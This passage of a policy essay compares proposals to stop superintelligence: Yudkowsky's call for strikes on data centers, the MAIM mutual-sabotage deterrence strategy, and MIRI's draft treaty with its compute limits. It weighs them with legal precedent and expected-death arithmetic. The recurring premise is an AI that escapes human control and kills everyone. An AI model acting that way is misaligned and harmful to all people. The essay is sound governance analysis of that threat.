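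He makes a better argument in the 2026 essay. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can regulate it. But a superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, so he considers it a matter for international treaties. A country that builds a potentially lethal AI also puts everyone else at risk without their consent, so it can't reasonably object if they stop it without its permission, any more than a mugger can object when his victim fights back.

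This is persuasive if the danger is real and the data center would bring it about, but the countries making the threat would decide both questions. A poor country outside the agreement might want a large cluster to search for a cure for a local disease. Under the 2023 wording, building the cluster would be enough to make it a target, and Yudkowsky had already said he would drop the exemption for biology if it caused trouble. The March 31 clarification is narrower, since it refers to a data center that "might kill everyone on Earth", but it still leaves open who decides which data centers those are.

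Critics also imagined the roles reversed, with China's leader becoming convinced of the danger and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI before China bombed Silicon Valley. Americans would almost certainly refuse, if only because giving in would invite more demands, and they might speed up their AI research and hide it. Yudkowsky can answer that a broad alliance with one fixed rule is more credible than a single rival making a sudden demand. But the threatened government would have the same reasons to refuse.

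Even so, he wrote that no plan could work if every country had to sign voluntarily, because "there's extraordinary, and then there's impossible". A single refusal would then doom everybody, which is the problem with vetoes that Bostrom and colleagues describe. The only option he sees is for some countries to act against others.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another. A public threat to bomb any country that builds a large cluster could therefore be unlawful even if no attack followed. The Charter has two main exceptions to this rule.

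One is authorization by the Security Council. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions or, under Article 42, military action. This takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States). All UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so a country that stayed out of an AI treaty would at least have accepted the body that ordered the strike. If the five permanent members supported a halt, they could make strikes on other countries lawful. But the Council could not authorize the strike on Russia that Yudkowsky imagines, because Russia would veto it.

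The other exception is self-defense, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept that a state may strike just before it is attacked. They often use a standard that goes back to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The standard requires that the need for self-defense be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

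A data center under construction does not come close to meeting this standard. Building it and training a powerful AI there take many months, leaving time for other measures. The host country may also have no intention of attacking anyone, since the fear is that it will lose control of what it builds. Supporters of a strike could reply that the standard dates from the age of steamships, and that bombing the building might no longer help by the time a superintelligence was about to attack. Yudkowsky's 2025 draft relies on this reasoning when it cites Article 51 for Protective Actions, its term for measures up to military force against a state developing superintelligence. Some governments have made similar arguments about nuclear weapons. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded in 2004 that anyone with good arguments and evidence for preventive war should take them to the Security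 Council.

A treaty could not easily get around these rules. Its signatories could promise not to treat strikes on each other as aggression, but they couldn't sign away the rights of a state that stayed out. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Governments could still negotiate new rules, and Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, urge lawyers to begin work on regulating AI.

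Once a war has begun, the law allows commanders to attack a data center if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The Intercept (2026) warned that as the Pentagon adopts more AI, data centers across the United States could become legitimate targets. On March 1, 2026, drones struck three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, identifies this as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centers in a military operation. The strikes show that ordinary weapons can reach such buildings, but they set no legal precedent for starting a war over a training run.

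### Two bombed reactors

Yudkowsky cites the precedent of Israel's June 7, 1981, attack on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said it had acted in self-defense against a future Iraqi bomb. Twelve days later the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspectors, but it imposed no sanctions.

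So Osirak is a precedent for bombing a suspected weapons project and getting away with it, but not for doing so legally. It is also a poor match for the TIME proposal, because Israel was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bombed Iraq, which belonged to it, whereas Yudkowsky wants the members of an agreement to bomb a country outside it.

He argues that without the raid Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. That is possible, but historians disagree. After the raid, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 war. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb, or it may have led Iraq to pursue one more seriously. A country that lost a data center could likewise spread its chips across smaller, hidden sites.

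Israel's attack in Syria is a better example for supporters of force. On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate, and the Security Council passed no resolution. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that it had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt it. The muted reaction did not change the law, but it suggests that other governments will sometimes tolerate a limited strike on a secret site, especially if the target country would rather not discuss it.

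Neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what Russia or North Korea would do. In 1994 the US government considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but negotiated instead, partly because a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in South Korea. Even strikes on weaker countries do not always stay limited. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and were at war with Iran eight months later.

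The 2003 invasion of Iraq is directly relevant to Yudkowsky's proposal. The United States and its allies went to war over weapons programs that turned out not to exist, and a coalition that relies on intelligence about hidden data centers could make the same mistake. Yudkowsky mentions "the later US misbehavior around Iraq" only to say that it does not change his point about 1981.

### Counting expected deaths

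The main argument for accepting a risk of nuclear war is that extinction would kill everyone, while even a terrible war would probably leave survivors. A large enough reduction in the chance of extinction could therefore be worth a considerable risk of war.

Let *p* be the chance that AI kills all eight billion people if nobody uses force to halt its development. Expected deaths are then *p* × 8 billion. Suppose that force would halve this chance but also bring a chance *r* of a nuclear war that kills five billion people, most of them through famine. Expected deaths with force would then be about (*p* ÷ 2) × 8 billion + *r* × 5 billion. This overstates the total, because nobody can die in both disasters, but the error is too small to matter here. All these figures are illustrative.

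| Chance of extinction without force | Expected deaths without force | With force and a 20% chance of nuclear war | With force and a 2% chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.92 billion | 4.96 billion | 4.06 billion |
| 10% | 0.80 billion | 1.40 billion | 0.50 billion |

If force carries a 20 percent chance of nuclear war, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99 percent would expect it to save about three billion lives on balance. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would expect a net loss of 600 million lives. At 25 percent, expected deaths are the same with or without force. This explains why critics could call the proposal reckless and still admit that it made sense given what Yudkowsky believed. Nobody has a reliable way to determine the chance of extinction. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, disputes that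 Yudkowsky and Soares have established it in their book.

The comparison depends as much on the risk of war as on the risk of extinction. If the chance of nuclear war is 2 percent, force is the better option even for the person who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent. At 2.5 percent, the two options are equal. "Some risk of nuclear exchange" could mean either figure.

A government deciding whether to bomb a particular data center would also need to replace the probability in the table with the chance that this cluster will produce a lethal AI before sanctions or a chip embargo stop it. If that chance is 5 percent, leaving the cluster alone would mean 400 million expected deaths, while a strike with a 20 percent chance of nuclear war would mean a billion. Given those numbers, even someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone should oppose the strike. Yudkowsky would probably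 reply that if one country defies the halt without being stopped, others will follow and the halt will collapse. He may be right, but the case for the strike would then also depend on a prediction about other governments.

People who also count future generations get a very different result. If extinction means losing a hundred times as many lives as there are people alive today, and humanity recovers from nuclear war, then even with a 20 percent chance of war, using force leads to fewer expected lives lost at any chance of extinction above 0.25 percent. Some critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else.

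None of these totals depends on who dies. The expected death toll is a billion whether a policy has a 20 percent chance of killing five billion people, gives every person on Earth a one-in-eight chance of dying, or is certain to kill a billion people in countries that refused to sign. People living near the target would also benefit if the halt prevented extinction, but they would face a danger that most other beneficiaries would not.

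### The book and after

Yudkowsky still accepts the use of force in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also argue that governments must be prepared to bomb unregistered data centers even if this risks nuclear war, because a data center could kill more people than nuclear weapons.

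They have since given more attention to measures that could make bombing unnecessary. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes how few companies make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. A country that lost access to this supply chain would probably need more than a decade to replace it. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can spot it. A government that hid 200,000 chips inside a mountain and ran them on diesel generators would need about 20 tank trucks of fuel every day.

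If this is right, other countries could usually detect a forbidden project early and cut off its supply of chips, and an airstrike would rarely be the only option left. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn that better algorithms will reduce the number of chips a dangerous AI needs. Smaller sites would be harder to find and to tell apart from harmless ones, so any strikes would rest on weaker evidence.

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky uses North Korea as his example instead of Russia, which he used in 2023. He imagines that the United States and China have agreed to a halt, and that North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He would have the two powers explain that they are terrified, ask North Korea to shut it down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with its roughly 50 nuclear bombs, because it must know how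 that would end. This example is easier to defend than the 2023 wording, since the target has stolen its chips and the two strongest rivals agree about the danger. Still, he would order the strike even if he expected North Korea to use its bombs.

He also rejects the claim that only a global tyranny could enforce a halt. Some people thought the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, but governments slowed their spread without a global tyranny. He writes that a ban on smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips to build a superintelligence would change very little for most people.

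### The five questions put to the airstrike

Yudkowsky sees some precedents for the situation and looks for lessons in Osirak, the origins of the world wars and the control of nuclear weapons. But he uses this history selectively. He cites Osirak without mentioning that the Security Council condemned the attack, and he sets aside the later wars in Iraq, where the people who were bombed learned how much harm a mistaken belief about weapons can do. Whyte's complaint about people who overlook earlier removals of Indigenous communities applies here in a milder form.

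Yudkowsky is more candid about haste than the activist who said there was no time to argue about social justice. He acknowledges that his proposal could lead to starvation and war, and he wants the halt to last for decades so that researchers can work without a deadline. But he justifies those harms by the danger alone. He sets no limit on how many people a strike or its consequences may kill, and he gives the threatened country no way to challenge the evidence before the strike.

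The first people harmed would be those who work in the data center or live near it, followed by everyone who depended on it. If the country retaliated with nuclear weapons, the dead could include people in places that had never built a large AI and had no part in the dispute. The powers that enforced the halt would also lose something, because they would have to give up their own most advanced AI, including military AI. Giving up a technology is not the same as being bombed, but the loss would be shared, unlike at Celilo Falls, where the fishing peoples bore it alone.

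The proposal would go ahead without the target country's consent, and Yudkowsky says that waiting for every country to agree would make it unworkable. The people living there would have even less say than their government, and they might die in the attack even if they opposed its AI program. Citizens of the allied countries could vote on the policy if their governments let them, but Yudkowsky does not require this in his article.

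The countries best placed to enforce the halt already have nuclear weapons and large air forces. They would decide which data centers were dangerous, and five of them could veto any Security Council action against themselves. They would lose the chance to dominate the world through AI, but they would keep their power to use force against weaker countries and gain a new reason to use it.

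## Sabotage between rival states as a deterrent

Yudkowsky wanted governments to use force to uphold an agreement. Two years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states would attack each other's AI projects without any agreement, and that fear of such attacks could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The three named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack on the other would be destroyed in return.

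### How mutual sabotage would work

Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, it may kill everyone, including people in China. If they keep control, they may use it to develop weapons that could disarm China's military, including its nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China would see a threat to its survival either way and would sabotage the project before it was finished. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments expect this, neither has much reason to try to build one.

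The clearest warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for a rival to overcome.

A worried state would begin with espionage. It could go on to covert sabotage that spoils a training run, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers. Broader hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI, are at the top of this escalation ladder. MIRI points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that going step by step gives the other side chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether it needs a stronger measure.

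This arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which also discusses a world of mutual sabotage threats, gives the same two conditions and notes that governments could strengthen both. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivals should explain the escalation ladder to each other, learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services, and build data centers in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. Governments would also have to leave some very valuable data centers exposed. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy fortification as a drastic escalation.

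### Description or recommendation?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. If so, Hendrycks and colleagues are not responsible for the danger, because they are only describing it. But in an article for TIME that same week, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they were less sure, and expected MAIM to become the default as nations recognized the possibility. The Center for AI Safety has also campaigned for the paper with the words "policymakers must put this strategy into action".

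Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that they can't tell whether the paper predicts sabotage or recommends it. A defender of the paper conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer, and separated the two claims. The factual claim is that states can spy on and cripple each other's large AI projects, and have reason to do so if a rival gets far ahead. The recommendation is that states should keep these projects open to spying and sabotage as technology changes, for example by threatening any project that moves into a large underground data center.

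The factual claim is only partly right so far. States can damage data centers, but MIRI asked in April 2025 why nobody was yet threatening or sabotaging AI projects to stop progress, apart from export controls on chips. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition and don't expect a sudden, profound disadvantage. States may still behave as predicted once they think a rival is close.

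### How it differs from a halt

MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, although Hendrycks and Khoja think verification and enforcement would make it more stable. Leading states would keep developing AI. The other two parts of the strategy are nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and other dangerous people, and competitiveness, which for the United States includes making more of its own chips. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. They hope deterrence will give governments a reason to develop ways to do both.

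If rival states relied on sabotage as a deterrent, each would decide for itself when another had gone too far. By contrast, MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow force only as a last resort under rules written in advance. Without such rules, the most alarmed state could start a war that every other government had judged unnecessary, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

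### Why it got a politer hearing than the TIME article

Both proposals could lead to missile strikes on a data center. But Yudkowsky wrote about extinction, while Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about the balance of power, in language that defense officials already use. In their own TIME article, they imagined the United States threatening cyberattacks if Beijing were about to build a superintelligence, and they didn't mention airstrikes.

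Yudkowsky had met hostile headlines, but MAIM received a detailed commentary within the month, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Its three authors were analysts at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. Lawfare, a legal and security outlet, interviewed Hendrycks, and a writer in the Washington Examiner thought that MAIM could deter a race or encourage collaboration (*Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*).

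The authors' positions probably made MAIM easier to accept, as did an escalation ladder that starts with spying, which governments do anyway. But the ladder's upper steps are no less severe than what Yudkowsky proposed, and MIRI opened its critique of MAIM by quoting his line about the airstrike.

### Could a rival see the project in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would be watching chips and data centers, which they can count, when a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to see. Senior US policymakers said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had needed far less money and hardware than its American rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise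 point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles.

Arnold worries that a government might miss a real breakthrough, or see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it is trying to build superintelligence. Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 large projects are dangerous and that spies classify 90 percent of each kind correctly. They would flag 9 dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. A government that fears permanent domination will be tempted to act on such alarms anyway, because ignoring a real one would be worse than acting on a false one.

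MIRI thinks that a red line at fully automated research would come too late, since a state reacting to it would have almost no margin for error. A rival could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, which suggests that this gradual approach has begun. MIRI also finds the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but may need inspections to know when to make the threat.

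Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair reply to the demand for precision, but it doesn't help with false alarms. A government watching a foreign AI project has to guess what the project will become, whereas the victim of a cyberattack knows when its power grid has failed.

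### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues object that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as a state whose project a rival sabotages, so it might as well try. If *G* is the gain from finishing the project, *L* the loss from not having one, and *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, then giving up yields −*L* and racing yields (1 − *s*)*G* − *sL*. Racing is therefore better unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

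Deterrence therefore needs a further penalty, *P*, for trying and failing, and *P* must be greater than (*G* + *L*) × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, the penalty has to exceed a ninth of what is at stake (*G* + *L*). If it succeeds half the time, the penalty has to exceed all of it. The money wasted on the failed project counts toward *P*, but it will do little to deter a state that thinks it is competing for world domination or its own survival.

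MIRI doubts that *s* would be high. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept advancing, only more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that exercises are weak evidence. But if sabotage only causes delay, states would have to threaten much broader attacks to deter anyone, and those attacks could easily get out of control.

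The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to a nuclear response. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are easy to damage. The data centers are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, most labs have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that MAIM can help even against a state determined to race, because the threat of sabotage makes that state spend money on protection and gives it a reason to choose less risky methods. This aim is more modest than preventing superintelligence,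 and it would hardly reassure someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks any successful project would kill everyone.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, visible missiles and a counterattack that survives the first strike. They judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong standard because nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's AI project before it is finished. The state therefore needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who did what.

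Mazarr's main objection to MAIM is that it would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. He argues that the Cold War didn't turn into open war because neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, which they described in September 2025 as "ongoing" preemption. The war with Iran that followed can't show that preemption usually fails to keep the peace, but it gives some reason to doubt that MAIM would be stable.

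*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. Even then, it would probably work only temporarily, since better chips and algorithms will make projects harder to stop. The paper doesn't reject deterrence outright, because deterrence could buy time for safety research and an unrestrained race could also lead to war.

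The dispute is largely about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer total dominance. In that case, rival states would have little reason to attack. If it came within days, they would have a strong reason but no time. Sabotage makes most sense if it arrives over some months, which is the pace Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

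### Little official support in 2026

No government is known to have adopted MAIM as its doctrine. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, no US office is responsible for extending deterrence to threats against AI. The agenda calls for principles on how the United States should respond if others steal its models or sabotage its infrastructure. Such principles would protect American projects from attack, whereas MAIM requires them to remain vulnerable.

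Strategists at RAND have moved in the same direction. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States also hide, disperse and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also seeks to discourage conflict by making the industry more resilient. If these strategists are right, several of the conditions for a stable MAIM would make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a rival that can't disrupt a fortified project may choose outright war.

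Others start with the fear that drives sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers governments that might attack because they expect the United States to use powerful AI to destroy their countries. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. They write that China doesn't yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States should avoid provoking it. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

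### States without leverage and people near the targets

Under MAIM, a state has influence if it can build a superintelligence or stop someone else from building one. Russia can do the second. Hendrycks and colleagues think it has little chance of getting superintelligence first, but they expect Vladimir Putin to threaten sabotage. A country that can do neither could ask to join the powers' talks on red lines, but it would have nothing to bargain with. It might still benefit, because if the threats work, no single state will dominate the rest.

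Some of these countries also contain the targets. Taiwan has chip factories, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes the destruction of chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of sabotage. The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 give some idea of the consequences of such sabotage, though they had nothing to do with stopping a training run. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the attacks cut off banking and payment services. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes disruption across the region and attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. An analysis in The Conversation (2026) suggests that Iran may have chosen the sites simply because they were large and fragile and had no air defenses of their own.

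Building data centers in remote places would reduce such harm, since fewer people would live nearby and rely on the same power lines, but it would also move the danger onto those few. The United States chose its nuclear test site in Nevada partly because the area was thinly populated, but the Western Shoshone regard that land as theirs under an 1863 treaty. Planners who look only at population density can easily repeat that choice.

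### The five questions put to mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues see some precedent for the danger. They rely heavily on the Cold War, and they write that a country with sole control of superintelligence might be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Whyte would recognize the history, but Hendrycks and colleagues use it to warn today's great powers about what might happen to them. They don't ask what peoples who lived through conquest learned from it. The Cold War also looks less successful to people who lived near the Nevada test site than to people in Washington or Moscow.

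The escalation ladder and the advice to build data centers in remote places are meant to limit harm, and neither has a counterpart in Yudkowsky's 2023 article. But the theory also gives each government a reason to attack in haste, before it is sure, and Hendrycks and Khoja call such an attack self-defense.

The lower steps of the ladder would mostly hurt the companies and governments that created the danger by racing. That is fairer than what happened on the guano islands. The higher steps would also hurt workers, neighbors and people whose banks relied on a data center that was attacked.

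No one formally consents to MAIM. The great powers might come to tolerate each other's spying, as the United States and the Soviet Union partly did, but they would do so because each could hurt the other. That is very different from the reciprocity Whyte has in mind, and it would exclude people who can't hurt anybody.

Wildeford and Delaney say that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power. They see this partly as a cost to the United States, which would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. A small country may well be safer in a world with several wary powers than in one with a single dominant power. But it would still have to live with whatever those powers decided to build, and it could buy only the chips they allowed.

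## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Mutual sabotage would let the great powers keep building AI, but this plan would require them to stop, possibly for decades. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on each. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will to adopt the treaty, and they expect any real agreement to look different.

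Yudkowsky's TIME article left open who would judge the evidence against a data center and how a country that chose not to join would be treated. Scher and colleagues had to settle both questions because they were drafting a treaty, and some of their most important choices are in its definitions.

### Limits on training and chips

Nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the amount of computation used in training. The times in the table assume that an H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centers, performs about 10^15 operations a second.

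| Size of training run | Rule | Time for the largest such run on 16 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | About a week | Under two minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | About two years | Under three hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | – | – |

A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of models that predate the agreement. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers could not train more capable general ones. Developers had passed the upper limit well before the draft was written. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short restatement of the plan, GPT-4 was the first of about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, ten times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous.

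For a training run between the two thresholds, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. It would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. A Kenyan university that wanted to train a medium-sized Swahili model, for example, would need approval from both superpowers. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the upper limit.

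Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they were, but small clusters would have to move. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

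Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster. This looks unrealistic, since an appendix to the draft allows two years to find the smallest ones. Military data centers might get lighter inspections, which Scher and colleagues concede could seem unfair to other countries.

### Why the draft also bans research

Limits on computation weaken as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall about 100-fold in a little over four years, and a run of 10^22 FLOP could match one of today's 10^24 runs. Sixteen chips could then train, in a week, the kind of model the draft was meant to prevent. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold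 each year, which would shorten the four years to about 13 months.

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research into spreading training across unmonitored sites, designing more efficient AI chips, and improving how they are made. The technical body would classify such research as either controlled, meaning scientists could pursue it under supervision, or prohibited. Members would have to stop anyone in their territory from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

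Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and impose penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where they worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Whistleblowers and their families would be entitled to asylum. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers could still escape notice.

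A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. In a post about countries that haven't signed the agreement, MIRI adds that researchers should know they risk arrest even if they move to one of them.

### A council of two

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement day to day, and approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. It could invite other countries to join its discussions, but not to vote.

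Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no halt would work without the two leading AI powers, and that two governments can change the rules faster than a hundred can. They expect that other powerful states might eventually join the Council, though MIRI now describes it as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of those two powers.

The rule on amendments is harder to defend. The Council could change any article with only its own members' agreement. Other countries could make suggestions, which the Council could ignore. A small country that joined the treaty could therefore become subject to rules it had never agreed to. Even the UN Charter, which favors five countries, requires two-thirds of all members to ratify an amendment.

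A member country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face military action if it later pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these exit conditions go beyond the precedents they could readily find. In an online discussion, a member of the team said they had little confidence in the particular terms.

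Under the draft's consensus requirement, either of the two Council members could also apparently block a short-notice inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other and gives both countries everything the technical body learns. A country without spy satellites would have to trust what those two chose to tell it.

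Taiwan would probably not sign because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The halt would depend on Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan, unlike China, would have no vote on the Council.

### What countries outside the agreement would lose

For "the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth", Article I would allow only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to outsiders. They would also need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders other advanced chips, a category broad enough to include the processors in ordinary phones.

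A country outside the treaty could still rent computing power from a monitored data center in a member country, but Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off this access too. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of outsiders' AI services, limit raw materials for their chip industries, and sabotage their prohibited research. It calls the treatment of North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of dealing with countries that seek dangerous technology.

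The treaty would also reward countries for joining. Members could use the coalition's computers for beneficial purposes, and richer countries would give poorer ones technical help and help cover their costs. Only Council members would pay for the agreement's regular budget. This matters to small countries because monitoring would cost them more in proportion to their economies, and they may have no AI industry to monitor.

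A government with no interest in superintelligence could still lose its supply of chips by refusing to join the treaty. It might refuse only because it objects to Chinese and American inspectors, or to rules that those two countries could rewrite.

### The rule on states that have not accepted a treaty

International lawyers call a country that has not joined a treaty a third state. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights "for a third State without its consent". Article 35 requires the country to accept an obligation expressly and in writing. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a legal commentary on a nearly identical article in a later convention, describes the consent rule as a fundamental principle of international law but also discusses exceptions.

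Most of the draft's economic penalties are compatible with this rule. A country that refuses to sell chips restricts its own trade and does not need the buyer's agreement, as with existing United States export controls. The refusal may break promises the country made under other trade treaties, but that is a separate problem.

The draft treaty claims that only members may own certain chips, but a country that bought 5,000 of them before the agreement and never signed it has no duty under the treaty to hand them over. Article XII goes further and allows action against non-members for activities "in violation of" the draft's training and chip rules, although a country cannot violate a treaty rule that does not bind it.

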